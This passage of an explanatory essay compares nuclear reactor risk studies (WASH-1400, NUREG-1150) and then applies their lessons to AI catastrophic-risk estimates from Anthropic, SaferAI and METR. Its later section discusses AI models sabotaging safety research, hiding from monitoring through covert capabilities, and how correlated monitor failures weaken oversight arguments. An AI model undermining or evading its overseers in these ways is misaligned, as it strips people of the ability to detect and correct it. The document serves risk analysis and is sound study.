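The committee checked one of the study's claims with a short calculation. Critics of the draft had worried that a melted core would contaminate groundwater, which would carry radioactive material into rivers. The team replied in an appendix to the final report that even in a fairly small river, with a flow of 13,000 cubic feet per second, the peak concentration of strontium-90 would be "well below" the permitted maximum. Strontium-90 is a long-lived fission product that collects in bone.

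Another part of the study gave the amount of strontium entering the water as more than 100 curies a day for a year (the curie is a unit of radioactivity). A cubic foot is 28.3 litres and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the river carries

13,000 × 28.3 × 86,400 ≈ 32 billion litres a day

Dividing 100 curies by this volume gives a concentration of about 3 billionths of a curie per litre, about ten times the limit of 0.3 billionths for public drinking water at the time. A river would need a flow of more than 130,000 cubic feet per second to dilute it to the limit.

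This error has little bearing on the number of deaths, because the authorities could stop people from drinking the water. But anyone with the study's own figures could have found it in a few minutes, whereas settling the disputes over cancer models required evidence that did not yet exist. The team repeated the mistake in its published reply to critics, and Lewis and colleagues listed it among their examples of inadequate responses to outside comments.

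Finding the figures was harder than doing the arithmetic. WASH-1400 was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and the committee's members described being sent from the main report to one appendix after another. They said the report lacked scrutability, meaning that a competent reader could not trace and reproduce a calculation without undue hardship.

### Early deaths in the Executive Summary

Most of the public and most policymakers read only the Executive Summary, which compared reactors with more familiar dangers. One of its tables gives the yearly chance of death for an individual:

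| Cause | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

WASH-1400 estimated in its graphs that fires, air crashes, earthquakes and similar events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people.

The graphs count only early deaths from reactors. WASH-1400 explains in a footnote that this was for consistency, because nobody had data on the long-term deaths caused by the other events. Its summary lists later cancers in a separate table. But counting only early deaths leaves out most deaths from a reactor accident, which would come years later, and very few from an air crash, which kills nearly all its victims at once. At a chance of one in a million per reactor-year, the study's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths, compared with roughly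 5,100 later cancers.

The summary puts an individual's chance of being killed by a reactor accident at one in 5 billion a year. For the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor site, that comes to 0.003 deaths a year. Yet another table in the summary puts the expected toll among the same 15 million people at two deaths a year, over 600 times as many. The study's probabilities for early deaths are far too low to produce two a year, so the larger figure presumably includes later cancers, although the table does not label it that way. The same table gives eight deaths a year from lightning, which makes lightning four times as dangerous as reactors, while the individual chances make it 2,500 times as dangerous. Reactors are safer in both comparisons, but a reader would form very different impressions of how much safer.

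Reviewers of the draft had repeatedly asked the team to label the figures "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities". The team did not respond, and the Lewis Committee called this failure egregious. The committee considered it incorrect to leave out later deaths, but equally incorrect to simply add them to early ones, because a cancer that kills someone at 75 takes fewer years of life than an accident that kills someone at 20, and analysts disagree about how to weigh the two.

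Reviewers had also asked the team to mark where the curves for other hazards switched from recorded events to extrapolation. Records show how often air crashes kill 100 people, but the summary's estimate that a crash kills 1,000 or more once in 2,000 years is an extrapolation. The final version did not mark the change, so readers could not see which points came from recorded events.

The AEC's regulators had raised a different problem, that the draft's average figures for individual risk hid large differences between people. Someone who lives beside a reactor faces a much higher risk from it than someone hundreds of miles away, just as people who live below a dam face a much higher risk from the dam than people who live far from it.

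Rasmussen's team wrote that they made no judgment on whether the risk was acceptable and left that to a broader part of society. But the committee thought that the summary and two chapters of the main report presented the results in a way that suggested it was. It objected that each of the other hazards has its own benefits and dangers, so reactors' low place on the list does not settle whether people should accept them. It quoted the economist John Maynard Keynes to show that people do not respond to probability alone. In Keynes's example, a healthy man of 56 ignores the one-in-10,000 chance that he will die within a day, but he would not be calm if his name were on one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery to choose someone to be killed at once.

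Lewis and colleagues found that the summary did not adequately show the full consequences of an accident or sufficiently stress how uncertain the probabilities were, and that this made it easy to misuse in public debate. They thought it was written in a "generally soothing tone" for the public, when a summary should give decision-makers the report's main findings. They would have preferred the NRC to publish any comparison with other hazards separately. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary four months later.

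## What NUREG-1150 found, compared with the Reactor Safety Study

NUREG-1150 covers five plants: Surry and Peach Bottom, which Rasmussen's team had analysed, plus Sequoyah in Tennessee, Grand Gulf in Mississippi and Zion in Illinois. Analysts at Sandia National Laboratories and other contractors did most of the work for the NRC. They drew new event and fault trees for the plants as they stood around 1988, and asked panels of specialists for probability ranges where data were lacking. They counted core damage, a slightly broader category than core melts.

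### Core damage from faults inside the plant

The table gives the results for internal events, meaning accidents that start with a fault in the plant's own systems or a loss of outside power. All figures are per million reactor-years, so the Reactor Safety Study's headline estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year would be 50.

| Plant | Reactor Safety Study | NUREG-1150, 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
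|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 46 | 6.8 | 23 | 40 | 130 |
| Peach Bottom | 26 | 0.35 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 13 |

The Reactor Safety Study's figures are close to medians, so they should be compared with NUREG-1150's medians. At Surry the estimate halved, from about one in 22,000 reactor-years to one in 43,000. At Peach Bottom it fell almost fourteenfold, from one in 38,000 to one in 530,000. Comparing Surry's old figure with its new mean would show almost no change.

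The Reactor Safety Study's estimates for its two plants differed by less than a factor of two, which made it seem reasonable to have them represent a hundred plants. In NUREG-1150, the medians for the same two plants differ by a factor of 12. Grand Gulf's median is about one per million, while the NRC found no very significant difference between Sequoyah and Surry. These results support the Lewis Committee's complaint that the Reactor Safety Study had ignored the differences between plants.

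The NRC advises caution about any core damage frequency below ten per million, because accidents left out of the analysis could matter more than those included. Almost all of Peach Bottom's range is below that level.

### The band for internal events

The Reactor Safety Study's uncertainty band extends a factor of 5 in each direction, so its top is 25 times its bottom. In NUREG-1150, the 95th percentile is 19 times the 5th at Surry and 37 times the 5th at Peach Bottom. The Lewis Committee had called the Reactor Safety Study's bounds greatly understated, yet NUREG-1150's band is narrower at Surry and only about 50% wider at Peach Bottom.

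These numbers do not support the committee's criticism of the old band, but neither do they show that the band was wide enough. The factor of 5 had to cover 100 reactors, most of which nobody had analysed, while each band in NUREG-1150 covers a single plant. NUREG-1150 also had about 15 more years of operating records to draw on, which should have narrowed the ranges for ordinary equipment.

The Peach Bottom results are some evidence that the Reactor Safety Study's error band was too narrow. The study's estimate was 26, and a factor of 5 in either direction gives a range from 5.2 to 130. NUREG-1150's median of 1.9 is below that range. Some of the drop reflects real improvements at the plant, which the 1975 band did not need to cover. The rest came from better analysis, which a good band would have allowed for.

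NUREG-1150's uncertainty band might also be too narrow. Reviewers of the first draft told the NRC that it was the first study to treat uncertainty about the models thoroughly, and that earlier studies had covered only uncertainty in the data. Adding a source of uncertainty should widen the band unless something else narrows it. Better records may have narrowed it, or the specialists may have been overconfident, and the band's width alone isn't enough to tell which.

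The committee's finding also covered accident sequences, and NUREG-1150's uncertainty bands for single types of accident are often very wide. At Surry, the 95th percentile is 13 times the 5th for pipe breaks, about 160 times for long power failures and about 180 times for failed shutdowns. In the Reactor Safety Study, the ratios were about 9 for small pipe breaks and 100 for medium ones. The band for the total is narrower because errors in the separate estimates partly cancel.

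The uncertainty band is widest for the accident in which valves in series fail and let high-pressure water into a low-pressure pipe. Its frequency at Surry ranges from one in 26 billion reactor-years to one in 190,000, a ratio of about 140,000. The mean is 33 times the median. This accident accounts for only 4% of the mean core damage frequency, so its uncertainty barely affects the total, but the accident matters much more for the number of deaths.

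### Earthquakes and fires

NUREG-1150 also includes full calculations of core damage from earthquakes and fires at Surry and Peach Bottom. The analysts ran the earthquake calculation twice, once with data from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and once with data from EPRI.

| Plant and cause | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, earthquakes (Livermore) | 0.39 | 15 | 120 | 440 | 1,100 |
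| Surry, earthquakes (EPRI) | 0.30 | 6.1 | 25 | 100 | 330 |
| Surry, fires | 0.54 | 8.3 | 11 | 38 | 70 |
| Peach Bottom, earthquakes (Livermore) | 0.053 | 4.4 | 77 | 270 | 5,100 |
| Peach Bottom, earthquakes (EPRI) | 0.023 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13 | 570 |
| Peach Bottom, fires | 1.1 | 12 | 20 | 64 | 58 |

NUREG-1150's uncertainty bands for fires are two to three times as wide as the Reactor Safety Study's published band, which had a ratio of 25. Its bands for earthquakes are 13 to 200 times as wide. The Reactor Safety Study had treated both causes as minor, so its band barely reflected the largest sources of uncertainty.

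The Lewis Committee had called an omission significant if it doubled the overall risk, which would take another 50 core melts per million reactor-years. Earthquakes and fires together exceed that threshold at both plants with the Livermore data, where their mean is about 130 per million reactor-years at Surry and 97 at Peach Bottom, but not with EPRI's data, where the totals are 36 and 23. T. Hsieh and David Okrent had suspected in 1976 that earthquakes might contribute significantly, and fourteen years later the answer still depended on which data an analyst used.

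At Peach Bottom, the median for fires alone is 12, more than six times the median for internal events. The median for all causes must be at least 12, since a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. The old figure was 26, so the overall fall was at most a little over twofold, compared with fourteenfold for internal events alone.

The most dangerous fires resembled the one at Browns Ferry. In Surry's emergency switchgear room, the cables of two duplicate power systems ran one above the other, about eight inches apart. A single fire there could start a leak in the cooling system and disable the pumps that should replace the lost water, without any other failure. The analysis already accounted for the fire protection rules that the NRC adopted after Browns Ferry.

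### Two sets of hazard curves

An earthquake hazard curve shows how often the ground at a site will shake harder than any given level. Analysts combine it with the chance that the plant fails at each level. Suppose moderate shaking damages the core 1% of the time and severe shaking 50% of the time. If moderate shaking comes once in 2,000 years and severe shaking once in 20,000, the core damage frequency is

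0.01 ÷ 2,000 + 0.5 ÷ 20,000 = 30 per million years

If severe shaking comes once in 200,000 years instead, the frequency drops to 7.5 per million. The plant is the same in both cases.

NUREG-1150 calculated earthquake risk at Peach Bottom and Surry twice, once with Livermore's seismic hazard curves and once with EPRI's. According to the NRC, the plant models, failure rates and success criteria were identical, so the hazard curves account for the entire difference in results. The mean core damage frequency was 25 times higher with the Livermore curves at Peach Bottom and about five times higher at Surry.

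Livermore, with NRC funding, divided the eastern United States into fairly coarse zones but allowed a wide range of views on how quickly shaking weakens with distance. EPRI used much finer zones and allowed very little uncertainty about that rate. Large earthquakes are too rare there to tell from the records which approach is better, and geologists had no model they all accepted.

The medians differ much less, by a factor of about 2.5 at Surry and six at Peach Bottom, because the long upper tail hardly affects them. The NRC considered the gap at Surry not very meaningful, because both bands are so wide that they mostly overlap.

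The gap between the Livermore and EPRI estimates can still matter for spending decisions. If core damage would cost $10 billion, a reinforcement that halves the risk of core damage from earthquakes at Peach Bottom is worth about $385,000 a year using the Livermore mean and about $15,000 a year using the EPRI mean.

This is probably the most informative disagreement in NUREG-1150, because the analysts changed only one input, so readers can see exactly where the difference comes from.

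### Changes in the plants and changes in the analysis

Rasmussen's team had found that pipe breaks were the main danger at Surry. In NUREG-1150, about two-thirds of Surry's mean core damage frequency from internal events comes from station blackouts, in which the plant loses both outside power and its emergency generators. At Peach Bottom, the Reactor Safety Study had found that the main dangers were failed shutdowns and failures to remove decay heat. In NUREG-1150, blackouts are the largest contributor there too, with failed shutdowns close behind. All other transients together contribute only 0.14 per million reactor-years, compared with about 20 from failures to remove decay heat in the earlier study.

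At Surry, the owners had connected the safety systems of the two reactors since 1975, so that each could draw cooling water from the other. The NRC estimates that these connections cut the frequency of core damage from internal events about threefold. Without them, the new median of 23 would be roughly 70, about 50% above the old figure of 46. This rough calculation suggests that improvements to the plant lowered the estimate by more than changes in the analysis raised it.

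One reason for the pessimism was an accident that Rasmussen's team had not identified. The pumps that circulate water through a pressurized water reactor have shaft seals that need constant cooling. In a blackout, the seals can overheat and leak, and the plant then loses water when it has no electricity to pump in more. Including these seal failures raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold.

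In 1978 the Lewis Committee reported that nobody had yet found a new accident that doubled or tripled the risk. At Zion, the leading accident in NUREG-1150 involved the seals on the reactor coolant pumps. The same cooling water served these seals and the pumps that would replace any leaked water, and all of it passed through one pipe. Losing the cooling water would therefore make the seals leak and also disable the pumps needed to replace what leaked. Zion's owner changed its procedures, and the NRC recalculated the accident's frequency to account for this.

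Other changes in the analysis lowered the estimates. The Reactor Safety Study had given no credit for operators recovering failed systems during an accident, except for restoring electric power. NUREG-1150 did give credit for this, as the Lewis Committee had wanted. At Peach Bottom, it allowed for operators venting steam from the containment building, and for some chance that cooling would continue after the building failed. Better computer simulations also showed that the reactor would produce less power after a failed shutdown than previously thought, which gives operators more time.

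Peach Bottom's low blackout figure depends heavily on its diesel generators, which had failed to start about one-tenth as often as the industry average. The NRC attributes this to good maintenance, so the estimate is valid only while that maintenance continues. Grand Gulf's low figure depends on a bolder assumption. The analysts left out any common cause failure of all three emergency generators because one differed from the other two in design and location.

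The NRC concluded that new equipment and procedures appeared to have reduced the core damage frequency at both Surry and Peach Bottom. For Peach Bottom, it names changes in both the plant and the method of analysis but does not give the share of each. Separating them properly would require applying the new method to the plant as it stood in 1975.

### Releases, deaths and the safety goals

Whether core damage harms the public depends largely on the containment building. The chance that it fails early, before much of the radioactive material has settled and before people have left, varies widely between the five plants:

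| Plant | Mean chance of early containment failure after core damage |
|---|---|
| Surry | about 1% |
| Zion | about 1% |
| Sequoyah | 12% |
| Grand Gulf | 50% |
| Peach Bottom | 56% |

At Surry, the release has a further 12% chance of bypassing the building through a broken pipe or steam generator tube. Multiplying these chances by the mean core damage frequencies gives about five early failures or bypasses per million reactor-years at Surry and 2.5 at Peach Bottom. Peach Bottom's core damage frequency is one-ninth of Surry's, but its frequency of accidents that could cause a large release is about half of Surry's.

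For Surry, NUREG-1150 estimates a lower risk of early deaths and later cancers than the Reactor Safety Study did. The earlier study's values fall in the upper part of NUREG-1150's ranges. The NRC attributes the lower risk mainly to a lower chance of early containment failure and smaller source terms (estimated releases of radioactive material). The earlier study's release estimates match the upper part of NUREG-1150's.

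Most of the remaining deaths predicted for Surry come from bypass accidents, and the early deaths come mainly from the failure of the valves in series. The upper end of the uncertainty band for that accident's frequency is 140,000 times the lower end. The narrow band on the total frequency of core damage is therefore a poor guide to how well anyone knows the risk to people living nearby.

Under the safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people within about a mile of it, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people within ten miles. The table compares these goals with the mean results for internal events, per reactor-year.

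| Risk to an individual | Safety goal | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early death | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| Death from cancer | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 2.5 billion |

Both plants meet both goals by at least a factor of 25. But all four results are below one in 10 million per reactor-year, and the NRC advises caution about any estimated risk at or below that level because of events that the analysts did not study. The comparison also leaves out earthquakes. NUREG-1150 follows earthquake accidents only as far as the containment building and does not estimate the resulting deaths, although on the Livermore curves earthquakes are the largest contributor to mean core damage frequency at both plants. Earthquakes also make early containment failure more likely. A supporting report on Surry includes some calculations of the earthquake risk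 there.

### Rasmussen's claim that the studies agree

Norman Rasmussen said that the two studies' estimates of the chance of a core melt agreed. This is fair for internal events at Surry, where the estimates differ by a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty range in either study. It is not true for Peach Bottom, where NUREG-1150's median is outside the Reactor Safety Study's range.

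Even at Surry, the two studies give similar totals but differ on what would cause the accident. Improvements to the plant lowered the estimate, while newly identified types of accident raised it. The new median would have been above the old figure without the connections between the two reactors, and further below it if nobody had noticed the risk from the pump seals. An engineer who had used the old study to decide what to fix would have worked on pipe breaks and paid less attention to blackouts.

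Agreement between two estimates is evidence only about the errors they do not share. Suppose the true frequency is T, both studies make a common error s, and each also makes an error of its own, u₁ or u₂. In logarithms,

ln E₁ = ln T + s + u₁ and ln E₂ = ln T + s + u₂

so that ln E₁ − ln E₂ = u₁ − u₂. The common error cancels. If both studies left out accidents that would triple the true rate, both would be three times too low and could still agree exactly.

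The NRC published both NUREG-1150 and the Reactor Safety Study, and both used event trees and fault trees, left out sabotage, and relied on judgment where records were thin. Their agreement at Surry is some evidence that the earlier total did not depend on an arithmetic error or an unusual choice such as the square-root method, which NUREG-1150 dropped. But the agreement cannot show that event trees capture most of the ways a core can melt. The operating record is a more independent check, and worldwide it suggests a somewhat higher rate of core melts.

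Some people who had worked on the Reactor Safety Study or reviewed it also took part in NUREG-1150 or its review. The NRC asked five experts under Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory to review how the first draft handled uncertainty. They included Rasmussen and Hanauer, who had recruited Rasmussen for the original study. The NRC also lists Rasmussen among the reviewers of the second draft. According to the NRC, Robert Budnitz of the Lewis Committee served on one of the panels that supplied probabilities for NUREG-1150. These people had rare experience, but their approval counts for less than an outsider's would.

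### The NRC's later studies

The NRC studied Surry and Peach Bottom again in its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, whose main results appeared in 2012. It simulated a few important accidents, including long blackouts, in much more detail than before. It found that the accidents would develop more slowly and release less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated, and that the risk of early death was essentially zero. It later varied the uncertain inputs for one blackout at each plant to see how much the results changed.

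This work tests the second half of the old calculation, from core damage to deaths. It does not give a new total chance of core damage, because the analysts selected accidents instead of trying to list them all. An accident missing from the earlier trees would probably be missing from the selection too. The work is also an internal check by the NRC on the results of its own earlier studies.

The NRC's latest plant study covers a site with two nearly identical pressurized water reactors, the pools that hold their spent fuel, and the dry casks that older fuel is moved into. NUREG-1150 left out the pools, the casks, and accidents that affect more than one reactor at a time. An analysis of one reactor at a time cannot represent an accident like Fukushima, where a single tsunami led to three meltdowns.

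In July 2026, at a conference in Pittsburgh, NRC staff still described calculating risk for the whole site as something no earlier NRC study had attempted. The model represents the site as it was in 2012. American plants have since added portable pumps and generators in response to Fukushima, but the analysts included this equipment only in a side calculation. The main results therefore leave out some of the plant's current defences against a long blackout, the kind of accident NUREG-1150 ranked first at both Surry and Peach Bottom.

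## How estimates of catastrophic AI risk are made and checked from outside

Most AI developers do not publish an estimate of the chance that one of their systems causes a catastrophe. They test whether a new model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and judge whether the model has crossed a threshold they set in advance. A few researchers outside the companies have tried to quantify AI risks using methods from reactor studies.

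### Thresholds for abilities

American aviation rules set a risk threshold by requiring that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds only for what a model can do. The equivalent for a reactor would be a limit on how much radioactive material it holds, with no estimate of how often the material escapes.

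The harm a model causes depends on its abilities, how many people want to misuse it, and whether safeguards stop them. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released one model in two versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. The two versions have the same underlying ability but presumably pose different risks.

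Developers also judge new models by comparing them with old ones. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new worrying signs. It had already rated Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. This internal check is a sensible way to save work, but if the rating for Fable 5 was wrong, the rating for Opus 5 is probably wrong too, and comparing the models would not reveal the error.

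Whether a model is judged to be below a threshold also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons once covered any model that could significantly help an attacker. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic changed it to cover only models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross, and notes that Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy document but a clarification in its system card.

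### Ratings in words

Anthropic also publishes a longer risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned models with powerful access inside an organization, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons.

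For misalignment, the report comes close to an event tree. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, explains its structure. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research. It divides the total risk into harm through those pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment. It splits the first part by type of misalignment and treats the risk from each type as the product of, in effect, how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely safeguards are to fail.

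But Anthropic gives the terms ratings such as "low", "very low" and "somewhat low" instead of numbers. Three low terms multiply to one in 1,000 if "low" means one in ten, but to one in a million if it means one in 100. Two readers could therefore accept every rating in the report and still disagree about the product by a factor of 1,000.

The terms also share a weakness, because several of Anthropic's claims depend on its first, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. These later claims rest on Anthropic's reasoning that it has not seen some kind of bad behaviour and would have seen it if it existed. Suppose three kinds of monitoring would each miss a problem one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. If there is a 5% chance that the model can hide from all of them,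 the chance that all three miss it is about 5%, or about fifty times as high. The later claims depend on the first in the same way that the invented plant's pumps and valve depended on their shared power supply.

Anthropic rates the risk from pathways outside its list as low. The LessWrong analysis criticizes Anthropic's argument for this as unsatisfying, because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and these were the best it could find. Rasmussen's team said much the same about their trees, but they could also compare their result with 200 reactor-years of operation.

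Some outside evidence affected the August report. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its normal safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, calls offensive cyber activity the largest cause of changes in the August report and traces this to the institute's test. Yet the August report has no chapter on cyberattacks and gives them no rating, and Anthropic had not reviewed the institute's transcripts when it published the report. The test was closest to an outside review, since it produced new evidence about the model's behaviour but no new estimate of risk.

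### Putting numbers on the risk

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, proposes a way to apply the reactor method to AI. Assessors search systematically for hazards, trace the steps from each hazard to harm, and record their reasoning. To estimate how likely a harmful scenario is, they multiply three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

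Multiplying invented values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1 gives one in 2,000. Under the proposal, assessors would use broad bands that span powers of ten, since nobody could justify precise values. Bands represent the uncertainty more honestly than a single number, but errors in them multiply. If an assessor puts each of the three terms one tenfold band too low, the product is 1,000 times too low.

SaferAI, a research organization, produced numerical estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to state espionage. For each, it estimates the yearly damage without AI and how AI would change it. It measures harm in dollars, and most of the nine scenarios are ordinary crimes rather than catastrophes.

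They considered building attack trees, the counterpart of fault trees, for a typical computer network. They decided against it because there was too little data on any one type of network and no single network could represent the rest, a difficulty Rasmussen's team also had when it used two plants to represent a hundred. Instead, they divided each attack into broad stages, all of which must succeed for the attack to succeed. Experts estimate the chance that each stage succeeds, assuming the previous one did. This accounts for some of the dependence between stages that multiplying unconditional probabilities would miss.

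### From a ransomware scenario to a dollar figure

One of the nine models concerns ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Murray and colleagues estimated these values for a world without useful AI:

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
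| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The stages of the attack multiply to a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. With damage of about $0.8 million per success, the yearly total is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Each input rests on several judgments. To estimate the number of groups, the team started with about 200 suitable gangs worldwide. They assumed that 40% attack firms of this size, 40% of those use the scenario's type of extortion, and 29% of those break in by the scenario's route, which leaves about nine. They found the sources for the extortion share unclear and used the one that was most directly usable. They estimated 150 attempts a year from how much work a gang could do and 350 from past records, and settled on 200.

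The lowest number of groups, 1, is the product of all the low values, and the highest, 40, is the product of all the high values. If each low value was a 5th percentile, this range is wider than a 90% range should be, because independent errors partly cancel.

The team also compared its result with reported ransom payments. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the ones in the model, global ransom payments would be about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis had reported $813 million for 2024. This internal check resembles the one Rasmussen's team did with failure records. It supports the estimate of ransoms without AI, which are about a fifth of the damage in the model, but it does not test the effect of AI.

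### What AI adds to the figure

Murray and colleagues estimated that effect using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. One consists of security puzzles and the other of real software flaws. The team asked experts how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nobody has data that link a benchmark score to the number of ransomware attacks, so the experts' answers are judgments.

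The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so the team did not use human experts for the other eight models. Instead, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, to simulate five different experts. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare the two groups.

With the best AI of 2025, the simulated experts' answers put the most likely loss from ransomware attacks on small firms at $103 million a year. The 5th percentile was $8.8 million and the 95th was $1.75 billion. The top of this range is about 200 times the bottom, compared with 25 times for the Reactor Safety Study's band.

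The $103 million estimate with AI and the earlier $102 million baseline were calculated differently, so their similarity does not show that AI makes no difference. The baseline is a product of the most likely values, while the new figure is the peak of a distribution from 100,000 Monte Carlo samples. Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values, as the team did for the baseline, gives about $260 million. Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values directly is statistically unsound. They compare means instead, and find that AI increases the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

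In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts' explanation was that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also attribute the reduction to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. As with the Reactor Safety Study's error factors, narrowing the range lowers the mean, so some of the apparent fall in risk may come from overconfidence.

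The human experts expected AI to increase the damage from ransomware attacks on small firms much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of gangs, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. If three factors were each 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times lower.

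The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. All five were the same AI model with different instructions, so they probably shared its errors, much as control rods of one design can share a defect. To combine the estimates, the team took all the factors in each Monte Carlo run from one expert. This keeps an expert's general optimism or pessimism from averaging out of the total, but it doesn't correct errors that all five share.

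Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions because their models leave out improved defences, do not treat extreme losses separately, and cannot cover entirely new attacks. They hope publishing the numbers will help experts find exactly where they disagree. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's post about the project, suspected that asking experts directly for the total risk would give better estimates. When the AEC polled experts that way in the 1950s, nobody could tell which of the assumptions behind their answers to question. A direct answer might still be more accurate if the detailed model leaves out something important.

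The project is an outside estimate, but SaferAI could not recalculate any developer's figure because developers do not publish yearly losses. One expert reviewed each baseline model, and one reviewed all the simulated estimates. The team chose these reviewers and usually accepted their suggestions on the baselines before publishing, so the reviews are closer to internal checks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

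METR, a non-profit organization that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first, a trial report titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and an internal review by two staff members.

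| METR's review | What it covered | What METR received | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts with and without redactions | Agreed with the assessment |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Evidence generally clear, more analysis needed in places |
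| May 2026 | Automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable models | Unpublished supporting evidence, including the questions of a staff survey | Agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate |

The May review contains the most serious disagreement. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and that the risk of a catastrophe from that cause was therefore very low. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that they could no longer rule out more dangerous abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

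METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey in detail. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was one in 10,000. A survey like this can show that employees do not expect something to happen, but not that its probability is very low.

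Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more doubtful on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If some employees had misread the question in the other direction, the follow-up would have missed their errors, so the corrections could only lower the result. One of the five never directly answered the question again, although Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

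METR also found a gap in the argument. Ruling out full automation of research does not rule out its dangers, because AI could create the same dangers by speeding up research enormously without automating all of it. For example, AI could run every experiment while people still chose the direction. In a reactor study, this gap would be a missing branch on an event tree.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It had made its own measurements of Opus 4.6, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. The Lewis Committee, by contrast, had no outside evidence strong enough to settle whether the Reactor Safety Study's estimate was right.

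All three are outside reviews. METR did not calculate a probability of catastrophe, and Anthropic had not given one that METR could recalculate. METR's agreement does not cover the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, because METR did not review them.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the May review or redact sensitive details. Anthropic used neither power, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. METR showed Anthropic its list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. It then wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for the corrections Anthropic planned. METR recommends the first, so that readers can see the faults it found before Anthropic corrected them (METR, 2026).

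### Three time horizons for one model

METR's own measurements also depend on judgment. It gives a model software tasks and compares its success with the time that skilled people need for the same work. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^k]

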